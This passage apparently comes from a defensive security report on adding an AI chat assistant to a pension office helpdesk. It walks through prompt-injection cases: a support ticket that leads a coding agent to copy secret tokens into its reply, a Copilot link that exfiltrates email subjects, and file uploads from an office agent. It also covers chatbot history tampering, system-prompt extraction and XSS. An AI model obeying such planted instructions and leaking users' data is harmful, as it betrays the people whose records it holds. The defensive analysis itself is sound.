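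The invented company in the demonstration had quite good permissions. Its database used row-level security, which limits each login to certain rows and so acts as a built-in ownership check. According to Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, customers could only create their own tickets and messages, and support staff could read and answer tickets but had no rights to the sensitive tables. A support worker who read the malicious ticket therefore could not have carried out its instructions.

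A developer asked an AI coding assistant to show the latest tickets. The assistant used a service account that bypassed row-level security. A customer's ticket contained instructions to read a table of secret access tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The assistant followed them, so the customer could read the tokens by opening the ticket. A single connector gave the assistant access to the private data, the customer's text and a way to send the data to the customer.

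Supabase recommends a read-only setting for the connector. This stops the assistant from writing secrets into the ticket, which is how General Analysis extracted them. Willison still saw an enormous risk in read-only access. The developer's assistant may have other tools, and one that can open a web page can also leak the data.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes measures that reduced the risk from instructions in stored records but did not eliminate it. The company had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model to ignore any commands in them, and tested these warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with language models to detect dangerous content. The company knew of no customer who had lost data this way. Row-level security had worked as designed, as the company pointed out, but it doesn't protect records when the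 assistant logs in with an account that the rule doesn't cover.

Its main advice is never to connect an AI agent to live data. A developer can follow that by using a test copy, but a pension helpdesk needs live data to answer the driver's question about the March payment.

Supabase also advises users to approve each tool call by hand, but warns that they will tire of it. In a later Anthropic study, which Willison summarised in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of those actions. The testers were developers with no callers waiting, so there is little reason to expect busy clerks to do better.

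### SearchLeak and the link to a trusted site

In June 2026, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search function. The instruction came in a link rather than a stored record, but the flaw is relevant here because of how the data got out and because an old, harmless feature again became a way to command a model.

Copilot's search page, like those of many websites, let a link contain a search term, so that clicking the link opened a page of results. A traditional search engine would only look for the words, but Copilot could also follow them as instructions. The attacker wrote a link with instructions for Copilot to find a recent email and put its subject line into the address of a picture. The victim only had to click the link. The Next Web noted that phishing filters were unlikely to flag it because it led to a real Microsoft site.

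Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* how the attack got past two further defences. Microsoft converted Copilot's answers into harmless plain text, but only once an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still producing it, so it requested the picture before the conversion. The page also restricted where pictures could come from, but it allowed Bing, whose image search would fetch a picture from any address it received. The victim's browser contacted Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the subject line.

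Some subject lines contain login codes, and Copilot could search everything the victim was allowed to see. The user-bound design worked correctly by keeping Copilot within the victim's permissions, but the attacker's instruction ran with those same permissions.

Microsoft has fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824. It rated the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The need for a click may partly explain the modest scores.

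Taler recommends that developers sanitize answers when the browser displays them and review every permitted site that fetches URLs on request. The second recommendation applies well beyond Microsoft, because a single permitted site can be enough to leak data. In January 2026, researchers found that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could contact only a short list of sites, but the list included Anthropic's own file service. An injected instruction could make Cowork upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service.

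### How often injections succeed

Leading models have become much better at resisting injections. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The result is in the model's system card, which sets out its test results.

A month earlier, according to Willison, none of 720 attempts to attack Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when the automatic check was on. Anthropic had commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to make the attempts in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen.

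Zero out of 720 is a very good result, though it isn't zero risk. If each attempt had a 0.4% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of 720 failures in a row would be

(1 − 0.004)^720 ≈ 0.056

or about 6%. The test therefore can't comfortably exclude a rate of that size, and attempts that share a scenario probably tell us less than independent ones would. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack that the check might miss, in which a software package tells the agent to run a second, malicious package as a routine step.

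Results from June 2026 are a little less clear. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card, highlighted a test of coding agents in which attackers adapted to the model's responses and had 200 attempts at each scenario. They succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that a reassuring headline obscured this. Both readings may be right, since Mythos 5 led on Gray Swan's benchmark but, according to Anthropic's own summary, scored between two earlier models on tests of coding and computer use.

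The pension office should be careful about applying these figures to its own helpdesk. Several come from coding agents with a vendor's full set of safeguards, and the office may well choose a cheaper model and build the rest of the system itself. In Mellafe Zuvic's test of hidden instructions, the cheaper models attempted the forbidden action about three times as often as the leading ones.

The figures from 2025 were far worse. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues, reports on a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, by direct and indirect injection, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Even at that rate, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much safer. The later results suggest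 that deliberate work on injection has helped where general ability did not, though the tests are too different to compare directly.

In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which examined 12 defences against injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had near-zero reported attack success rates in their original tests, which mainly used existing attacks. The researchers instead designed attacks for each defence, adjusted them after every failure, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. When a vendor advertises impressive test results, a buyer should ask whether the attackers were allowed to adapt.

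### Designs that limit the damage

Some developers start from the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and arrange the system so that obedience achieves little.

One defence is to fix the plan before the model reads anything from outside. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to read the latest enquiry in the driver's file and draft a reply. The model first lists its steps: fetch the message, draft an answer, and save it for the clerk. The chat server then allows only those steps. When the model reaches the stranger's paragraph about bank details, it can't add a search for other members. The stranger's text can still lead the model to write a bad draft, because the server only restricts which steps the model takes.

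Developers can also split the work between two models: a reading model that reads the stranger's message but has no tools, and a planning model that has the tools but no access to the message. The reading model might have to choose one of five labels for each enquiry, such as "address" or "statement", and ordinary code rejects any other reply. An instruction in the message to steal bank details then can't reach the planning model, though it can still cause the reading model to choose the wrong label. Most of this protection is lost if the planning model reads free-text replies from the reading model.

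*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. CaMeL combines these ideas and also records where each piece of data came from. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program. A separate reading model extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and the people who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's rules.

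At the pension office, a clerk might ask the system to send the driver the statement requested in the latest enquiry. The program fetches the message, uses the reading model to identify the year it concerns, fetches that year's statement and sends it to the address on file. If the message asks for a different address, the program has no step that uses it. If the clerk's request did call for an address from the message, the label would show that the address came from the public form, and a rule could stop the statement from going there. This is close to what Hardy wanted in 1988, since permission stays attached to the particular thing and doesn't depend on the program's judgment.

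The protection makes the assistant somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each answer more expensive. Requests such as "do what this email asks", which an attacker would most like to exploit, are part of the difficulty because nobody can plan the steps without reading the email.

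Losing seven percentage points is a reasonable trade for a system that holds medical reports. But somebody at the office also has to write the rules on which data may go where and keep them up to date, and the benchmark doesn't measure that work. The guarantee covers only actions and the movement of data, so it doesn't prevent a summary from falsely stating that the caller has proved their identity. Supabase recommends CaMeL to those who run the whole system, including the model, so a small office that buys a finished helpdesk may not be able to use it.

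The office could get much of the benefit from a simpler design. Form messages, emails and uploaded documents would go to a model that has no tools and only chooses a label and copies out a date. Clerks would open the originals themselves. The main assistant would see the label, the date and the records that the office's own staff wrote, and the chat window would show its answers as plain text, with no outside pictures or links. David C also advises operators to log failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to get the wording right, and a clerk's assistant that tries to call a function it doesn't have should be investigated. A stranger could still get an enquiry filed under the wrong heading, but clerks have handled misfiled enquiries since the form went online.

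## New code, new copies of the data and new credentials

Even if the pension office repairs all five of its old weaknesses before launch, it will still have a new chat window and chat server, a transcript store that fills up with members' details, and a contractor whose computers hold a key to the backend. Each of these can introduce security flaws of its own.

### New code

A model doesn't retain the conversation between runs, so a program has to store it and resend it with every new message. At the pension office, the chat server does this. Other developers store the conversation in the user's browser, which sends all of it back each time. That is simpler to build, but users can edit anything their browser sends.

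*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a flaw that Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found in the public chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel. The chatbot kept the conversation in the user's browser. Eurostar's server filtered each new message and issued a signature, a code proving that the message had passed. But when the browser sent the conversation back, the server verified only the newest message's signature. Donald sent a harmless new message and rewrote an older one, and the model received the rewritten text as if it had passed the filter. The chatbot then revealed which model it ran on and its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions.

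The system prompt instructed the model to answer in HTML, the language of web pages, so that answers could link to help articles. The chat window displayed this HTML unfiltered, including any scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. Donald could therefore get the chatbot to produce an answer that ran a script, though only in Donald's own browser. The server also didn't verify conversation and message identifiers, and accepted any short word in place of the long random values that Eurostar's own software used. An attacker might have been able to combine these flaws to plant a script in another customer's chat. Donald didn't test this because other customers' conversations were out of bounds.

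Eurostar has fixed the flaws, but it was slow to notice the report. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, the researchers wrote to the company's address for reporting security flaws on 11 June 2025 and again a week later, but got no answer. Eurostar had meanwhile changed or outsourced its reporting process and could find no record of the message. When the researchers persisted, the company accused them of blackmail.

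#### Did it matter?

Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a customer login protected all data. Hackaday (2026) noted that Donald could target only himself with the script and did not access any other customer's data.

A developer of Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, went further on mldangelo.pages.dev and argued that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities. In the developer's view, a vulnerability should let an attacker cross a security boundary and do demonstrated harm. Getting past the guardrail of a public chatbot that has no tools only changes the text it produces. System prompts aren't necessarily secret, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. The unfiltered HTML was a real bug, but companies that pay for bug reports often reject scripts that affect only the person who planted them. The developer would have taken the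 report more seriously if it had shown someone reading another customer's bookings, or a script running in a support agent's browser.

Pen Test Partners had conceded much of this. Donald wrote that "the bigger risk" begins once the chatbot is allowed to access personal data or account details, and the firm told City AM that the same weaknesses could become far more serious as the chatbot gains functions.

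The critic seems right about the chatbot that Donald tested. But the pension office's assistant reads members' files from its first day. If it stored conversations in the browser, a stranger could insert a fake earlier reply in which the assistant appears to confirm their identity. That might be enough to get a password reset if the office let the model decide when to allow one. A proper check in the backend would not be affected, which supports the critic's view that bypassing a guardrail matters most when the system relies on that guardrail for authorisation.

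Eurostar's mistake is also common. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 ready-made chatbot plugins for websites. Eight, used by 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether anyone had altered it. Forged histories, which could include fake messages from the operator, made attacks three to eight times as likely to succeed. Strict standing instructions could stop visitors from using a chatbot for unrelated work such as programming, but did much less to stop attackers from making it call a tool with arguments they chose, which is the greater danger for a helpdesk.

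The figure of 8,000 probably overstates the number of live targets. The researchers found the sites by searching web pages for traces of the plugins, and when they checked 200 sites by hand, only 125 had a working chatbot. They also excluded more expensive products such as Zendesk, which they consider less prone to these problems. The maker of the most widely used plugin fixed the flaw after they reported it, but many other plugins remained vulnerable.

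#### A script that runs in the support agent's browser

Five months before Pen Test Partners published its findings, other researchers had found a chatbot whose unfiltered answers could affect other people. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack on the computer maker Lenovo that took a single 400-character message. The message asked about a laptop, then requested the answer in HTML with a picture that didn't exist. When the browser failed to load the picture, a script in the answer sent the browser's session cookie to the researchers. That cookie contains the session token, so anyone who has it can act as the logged-in user.

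So far the attacker has stolen only their own cookie. But Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history, and a customer could ask for a human agent. When an agent opened the conversation, the script ran again in the agent's browser and sent the attacker the agent's cookie. The attacker could use it to log in to the support platform without a password and perhaps read other customers' chats. This kind of flaw, in which a web page runs a script that an outsider supplied, is called cross-site scripting (XSS) and is much older than language models.

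Cybernews also warned that an attacker might run commands on Lenovo's systems and spread to other machines, but this is speculation because Cybernews didn't attempt either. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot could let hackers run malicious*, the researchers reported the flaw on 22 July 2025, and Lenovo had mitigated it by 18 August.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 that is even more similar to the pension office's. A business bank's assistant, which could read customers' data and start actions in their accounts, had the same display flaw. Within two minutes of starting to use the assistant, the tester got a script to run in their own chat. To reach other customers, the tester hid the script in an invoice as white text. A customer who uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee would have given the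 script control of their banking session.

The tester also sent the script in the reference lines of two one-cent bank transfers. Banks allow only 140 characters there and forbid the angle brackets that HTML needs. That restriction would almost certainly have protected an ordinary web page, but the tester wrote the forbidden characters in another form and the assistant converted them back. The tester also repeated some of the instructions in the chat, so the demonstration doesn't quite prove that an innocent question about this month's payments would have triggered the attack.

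The bank at first judged that the flaw affected only the user who triggered it, as the critic did with Eurostar's flaw. The bank corrected this after the tester explained. Whether such a flaw can affect other users depends on where the text in an answer can come from and who else will see it. Both can change when an organisation connects a chatbot to its records or lets clerks take over conversations.

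#### Checks on the server, plain text in the window

The pension office should keep the conversation on its own server and accept only the new message from the browser. If the software can't work that way, the server has to verify the whole conversation each time, using one signature that covers all the messages. Separate signatures would still let a user delete or reorder messages. The server should also tie each conversation's identifier to the session that started it, so it can check that a user owns the conversation they request.

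The window should display the model's answer as text, so that any HTML in it appears as harmless characters. The bank made essentially this change and reported a fix about two and a half hours after acknowledging the problem. If the office wants answers to link to circulars, the model can give a circular's number and ordinary code can build the link from an approved list. The screens where clerks read conversations need the same treatment, and they are easy to forget because the supplier mostly demonstrates the members' window.

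A content security policy, which Salesforce used for images, can restrict scripts too. The bank had no such policy. The office can also set its session cookies so that scripts can't read them. This would block the kind of theft in the Lenovo case, but a script could still send requests through an open session, which is what the bank's tester did.

Cybernews also recommends a list of permitted characters for everything users type, but that is impractical for a chat, where people write in several languages and paste in parts of letters. The bank's assistant had an input filter, which blocked an obvious version of the script but let a less familiar one through.

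### New copies of the data

A member who retired early with multiple sclerosis asks the assistant whether part-time work would reduce the pension. Only certain staff can open the file that holds the medical report. The question and answer are saved in the transcript store, perhaps with the payment figures that the assistant looked up. The old system's permissions don't apply there, so the people who can read the transcript may include developers who trace errors, the contractor's support staff and a manager who samples conversations for quality.

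#### McHire

McHire, a hiring platform used by about 90% of McDonald's franchisees, shows what can happen when nobody protects such a store properly. Applicants give their contact details and preferred shifts to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours looking for flaws. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, they report that prompt injection failed, apparently because Olivia was restricted to prepared replies.

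They then tried the login page for restaurant owners, which had a link for Paradox.ai's own staff. An easily guessed default password let them in as administrator of a test restaurant. According to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025), the company had abandoned this test account in 2019. The account gave them no real applicants' data, but it let them see how the system worked. An internal function that fetched applicants' chat records by number had an IDOR. When they lowered the number of their own test application, they saw a stranger's contact details.

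The records contained names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and everything the applicant had entered. They also contained a token that anyone reading them could use to log in as the applicant and see the original messages. Anyone with a genuine McHire account and access to an inbox could also have used the IDOR, without the default password.

Carroll and Curry put the number of exposed records at more than 64 million. Their test application was numbered around 64 million, so the figure seems to come from the numbering. If so, it counts applications or chats, and someone who applied to three restaurants would count three times. The title of their account refers to 64 million applications, but the text refers to applicants. The figure describes records that could be accessed. Carroll and Curry report no mass download and say they began contacting the companies as soon as they realised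 the potential impact. The password stopped working less than two hours after their report, and Paradox.ai confirmed the repair the next day.

The one chatbot-specific attack on Olivia failed, but the conversations were exposed through a login page and a missing ownership check that an ordinary test of the web application should have found.

#### Sears and Lilli

Sometimes an intruder doesn't need a password at all. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler reports finding three publicly accessible databases with about 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services, a US repair business. The records included chat transcripts, audio recordings and call transcripts. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) instead gives 3.7 million as the number of chat transcripts alone, and adds a further 1.4 million recordings. Some recordings ran for hours because the system kept recording household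 noise after the call had ended, so Sears held information that its customers had never meant to give it.

The consulting firm McKinsey had a similar store behind Lilli, its internal assistant. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that on 28 February 2026 the start-up's automated attacker found 22 backend functions that required no login. One of them, which saved users' searches, used parameterised queries for the search terms but inserted field names directly into the SQL, and the attacker injected commands through those names. CodeWall says this gave it access within two hours to 46.5 million unencrypted chat messages.

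These are CodeWall's own counts, and the company sells such tests. But it says McKinsey closed all the open functions the day after receiving CodeWall's report, which suggests the flaw was real. Wharton adds that McKinsey found no evidence of access to client data beyond the test. The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, who called the causes classic application-security failures that happened to reach an AI system.

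But Rai thought it was new that the flaw let an intruder change Lilli's system prompts, which were in the same database. As far as its account shows, CodeWall only read data. Someone with the same access to the pension office's database could add an instruction to give members a false phone number for confirming their bank details. The assistant would then give that number to every member who asked, without any prompt injection. The office should keep the assistant's standing instructions apart from the transcripts, in a place that the chat server can read but not change.

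#### Transcripts held by somebody else's supplier

A copy can also end up with a company that the user has never heard of. Notion, which makes a note-taking program, used an outside company called Fireworks AI to run some of its language models. Notion also sent Fireworks transcripts of customers' chats with its assistant so that a model could sort them by subject for Insights, a feature that showed customers how they used the assistant.

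In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks twice. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The safety of chats typed by Notion's customers therefore depended on the security of at least three companies.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes a breach at Fireworks, where Notion had stored data. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion cut the connection by the next morning and on 4 November deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed customer data too, and Notion found chat transcripts in the affected set, which the deletion had come too late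 to protect.

The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, a figure also reported by Arghire (2026) in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. For the vast majority of these workspaces, the transcripts weren't labelled with a name or workspace and contained no results of tool calls. That probably limited the damage considerably, but a conversation without these labels can still identify someone. A pension member may well write their own name, or mention being the widow of a driver who died in an accident that the local paper covered. Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into the chat. Gonzales (2026), in *Notion Breach Fallout*, reported on 17 November that the exposed data included keys to other companies' services.

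*Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion's help page, which says that Fireworks had agreed by contract to keep no data but that "data was retained". According to Fireworks' own bulletin, as reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), its model-running service kept nothing by default and there was no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. Both statements could be true if the transcripts reached Fireworks as stored datasets for the sorting jobs rather than as live requests, but this is a guess, and neither company has publicly explained the difference. A customer who relies on a supplier's promise to keep no data should ask which of the supplier's services it covers.

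#### Keep less, for less time

An organisation can't lose a transcript that it has already deleted everywhere. If the pension office's helpdesk has 5,000 conversations a day and keeps them for two years, the store holds

5,000 × 730 = 3,650,000 conversations

With a 30-day limit, it holds 150,000, about 4% as many. The limit also has to apply to backups and suppliers' copies.

Short retention makes it harder to investigate a long attack, such as the six weeks of Instagram takeovers. The office can avoid much of this problem by keeping its log of each session's tool calls for longer, without the conversation text.

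Before saving a conversation, the office can remove sensitive details from it. Results of tool calls are the easiest to leave out, because the originals are still in the backend. A program can also recognise bank account and member numbers by their format. It will be much less reliable at recognising that a sentence about a wheelchair reveals an illness, so redaction doesn't replace access rules. The transcript store needs its own ownership checks, and the contractor's staff should be able to open a conversation only when they have a reason to.

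### New credentials

Many organisations buy their chat assistant from a specialist vendor. If the assistant looks up records, the vendor's computers need a credential for the customer's system. ServiceNow's mistake of shipping one secret to every customer was an extreme case, but a vendor that gives each customer a separate credential still keeps them all together. A thief who breaks into the vendor once can enter many customers' systems.

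#### Salesloft Drift

This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites that belonged to the sales-software firm Salesloft. Many had connected Drift to their Salesforce records using OAuth tokens, which are keys that one online service issues so that another program can use an account there without its password. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) points out that Salesforce trusts these tokens and that they can give lasting access without a stolen password or a second login step.

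*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, describes how an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The theft began on 8 August or earlier and continued until at least 18 August. The attacker took user lists and support cases, among other data, then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to cloud services. Google's researchers think these credentials were the main aim.

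People paste passwords into support cases when something doesn't work, so those cases are a good place to look for credentials. One stolen token could therefore open old records, which could contain credentials for other systems. The pension office's case notes might also hold a few passwords, perhaps from members a clerk once helped to log in.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but the figure doesn't show how many of them lost data. The researchers found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Because the requests came with a valid token from a program that the customers had approved, the customers' own defences had little to detect.

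Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. At first Salesloft said customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token Drift held as compromised.

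#### The same pattern in 2026

The Fireworks breach spread through credentials as well. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes two other customers that traced incidents of their own to the company. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and Uber says an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driving-licence data there without setting off any alerts. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained other, unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to tamper with a software extension that Cursor distributed.

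Thieves also want the key that the chat server uses to pay for the language model. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, describes hackers stealing such keys from several AI-related companies. They resell the access, and the victim is billed for its use. Greig reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. The pension office can cap this loss with a spending limit, though the helpdesk would stop working if a thief used up the allowance.

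#### Narrow tokens that expire quickly

The office should give its vendor a credential that opens only the functions the assistant needs. David also advises customers to restrict each key to certain networks. If a key works only from the vendor's servers, a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere, but an intruder inside those servers still can.

A short lifetime helps only if the thief can't renew the token. According to The Hacker News, the attackers in the Drift case also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. If user-bound tokens can be renewed only through the member's active login, the vendor holds no refresh tokens for an attacker to steal.

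The difference is large for a single theft. Suppose 5,000 members use the chat during a ten-hour day and each receives one token that lasts five minutes. On average, the number of valid tokens at the vendor is

5,000 × 5 / 600 ≈ 42

A thief who copied all the current tokens would have a few minutes' access to what 42 members can see, whereas a stolen service account key would open 400,000 full files until someone cancelled the key. An intruder who stayed inside the vendor's systems could still collect each new token as it arrived, about 5,000 a day. The office therefore also needs an alarm for unusual requests from the vendor, and Uber's experience suggests testing that it works.

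Finally, the office must be able to cancel the vendor's access without asking the vendor. Notion disconnected Fireworks overnight. To do the same, a pension office needs a list of every key the vendor holds, someone on duty who knows how to cancel them, and enough clerks to answer the phones while the chat is off.

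## Does a guarded assistant make the records safer?

The vendor selling the pension office its helpdesk has a good argument that the assistant makes the records safer than they were before. The old website accepts whatever request a browser sends, and the clerks on the phones can open all 400,000 files. The assistant offers members only a few functions, and a filter blocks any answer containing someone else's bank details. Unlike a clerk, the assistant can't be bribed and doesn't get tired. The log records each question in the member's own words, so an investigator can see what the member wanted as well as which file they opened. Software can also flag members who repeatedly ask about their neighbours.

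Meta (2026) made a similar case in a March post, *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*. It said its new support assistant would work around the clock, typically reply in under five seconds and carry out requests such as resetting passwords. The post also described an AI system that had prevented an account takeover by noticing a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which would look harmless to a human reviewer. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's examples of these decisions did not include password resets.

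About four weeks later, attackers began taking over Instagram accounts through a Meta support tool that sent reset links without properly checking the address. 404 Media quoted the passage about preventing takeovers in its report on the attacks. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the passage describes a separate system that enforces Meta's content rules, and Meta did not claim that the support assistant could prevent takeovers. But a buyer who reads such an announcement should ask which system each claim describes.

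According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), new account hacks on the two platforms fell by more than 30% worldwide in a year. Meta's new assistant can't explain much of that fall, because the company only previewed the assistant in December 2025.

### What went wrong at human helpdesks

The vendor's point that staff can be deceived has the most evidence behind it. In April 2025, intruders got into the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer, which expected the attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million before insurance payments. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told members of parliament that the intruders had used "sophisticated impersonation" (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said they posed as a particular person, had that person's details, and got in partly through a third party.

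Norman did not say who had believed them. A helpdesk seems likely, because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *incidents impacting retailers*, responded to the attacks by advising organisations to review how their helpdesks handle password resets. But the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reports that the criminals also pretended to be IT helpdesks. Replacing the real helpdesk with an AI would not prevent this trick, because the victim never contacts the real helpdesk.

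Much more detail is available about an attack on Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, though it comes from one side of a lawsuit. In August 2023, hackers phoned the IT helpdesk that the contractor Cognizant ran for Clorox. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* gives Clorox's account of the calls. The hackers asked for a new password for one employee's account and said they had no password for the company network either. The agent reset both. When they said the employee's second login step wasn't working, the agent reset that too, and later changed the phone number that received the login codes.

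Clorox alleges that nobody asked the callers to prove their identity. The hackers logged in, gathered information about the company, and then used the same trick on an IT security employee's account, which had far wider access. Clorox wants $380 million in damages. Cognizant blames Clorox's "inept" security and says it was hired for a narrow job and did it reasonably. A California judge threw out one claim in March 2026 but let most of the case continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

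Clorox had written rules. Helpdesk agents were supposed to use an identity tool called MyID. If it was unavailable, they had to ask for the manager's name and the employee's username, and email both people about any reset. Clorox says the agents skipped all of these steps.

A password-reset function that requires an identity check won't skip it because the caller sounds stressed, whether a person or an AI tool handles the call. If Clorox's reset function had refused to run until MyID confirmed the caller, a careless agent could not have given the hackers a new password. Meta used an AI tool instead of a human agent, and attackers still got in because the code behind it lacked a working check.

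An attacker can make repeated attempts much faster on an AI helpdesk than on a human one. If a call takes six minutes, 300 attempts on one human agent take 30 hours, and by then somebody has probably mentioned the odd calls to a colleague. An assistant that replies in five seconds can handle 300 attempts in 25 minutes. Every conversation also runs on the same model, so a trick that works once will probably work again, whereas the next clerk may be more suspicious than the last.

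### A new route leaves the old ones open

Let W be the set of records that someone without permission can reach through the pension office's website, P the set they can reach by phone, and C the set they can reach through the chat. The total exposure T is the union of these sets, meaning every record that belongs to at least one of them:

T = W ∪ P ∪ C

Adding C can make T larger or leave it unchanged. T shrinks only when the office closes or repairs an existing route.

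Suppose the vendor's guardrails are perfect, so that C is empty. The bus driver asks the assistant for a neighbour's summary, and the assistant refuses. The driver then opens the old website, changes the member number in the browser's request and reads the neighbour's address and bank account. This request doesn't pass through the chat's filter or appear in the chat's log. W and T each still contain 399,999 summaries.

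The same reasoning applies to the chance of a break-in. Suppose the website has a 10% chance of one this year and the chat has a 2% chance, independently of each other. The chance of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8%

If the office took the website offline and sent everyone to the chat, the chance would fall to 2%. If it keeps both, even the best guardrails can't bring the total chance below 10%.

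Attackers can use whichever route is weakest, even if most members move from the website to the chat. The website would then have less traffic, which may make a strange request there easier to notice if somebody reads the log.

### Repeated attempts

A guardrail that stops 99% of attacks sounds strong, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt gets through with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

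1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, the chance grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over 300 attempts, the guardrail could fail no more than about once in 30,000 attempts. A tester would need roughly 90,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that it meets that limit.

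Real attempts are often not independent. If a filter always returns the same result for the same text, sending one message 300 times is no better than sending it once. Or suppose an attacker knows only one trick, and there is a 1% chance that this guardrail is vulnerable to it. If it isn't, the trick never works, so repeated attempts don't raise the attacker's chance above 1%.

Attackers who learn from refusals succeed more often than the formula predicts. Suppose p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every ten attempts, reaching 10% for the last ten of 100. The chance of at least one success is then about 99.7%, compared with 63% if p stays at 1%. The pension office should plan for such attackers, because defences against prompt injection did badly once researchers adapted their attacks.

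#### What a rate limit changes

A rate limit reduces n, the number of attempts. If the office allows each member 20 questions a day, an attacker with one login has an 18% chance of success on the first day and a 63% chance by the end of the fifth. The limit mostly gives the office time, which helps if someone investigates the alarms during those five days. An attacker with 15 stolen logins can make all 300 attempts on the first day.

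Limits are weaker for password resets, because the person asking has not logged in. The office could instead allow three attempts a day for each member number, which would hold the risk to any one member at about 3% a day. But a thief willing to take any member's pension can make three attempts on each of 100 members, and the chance of at least one success is back at 95%.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Norman told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that about 50,000 people worked on Marks and Spencer's systems, and that an attacker potentially had to be lucky with only one of them. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling for an impostor, the chance of at least one doing so would be 99.3%.

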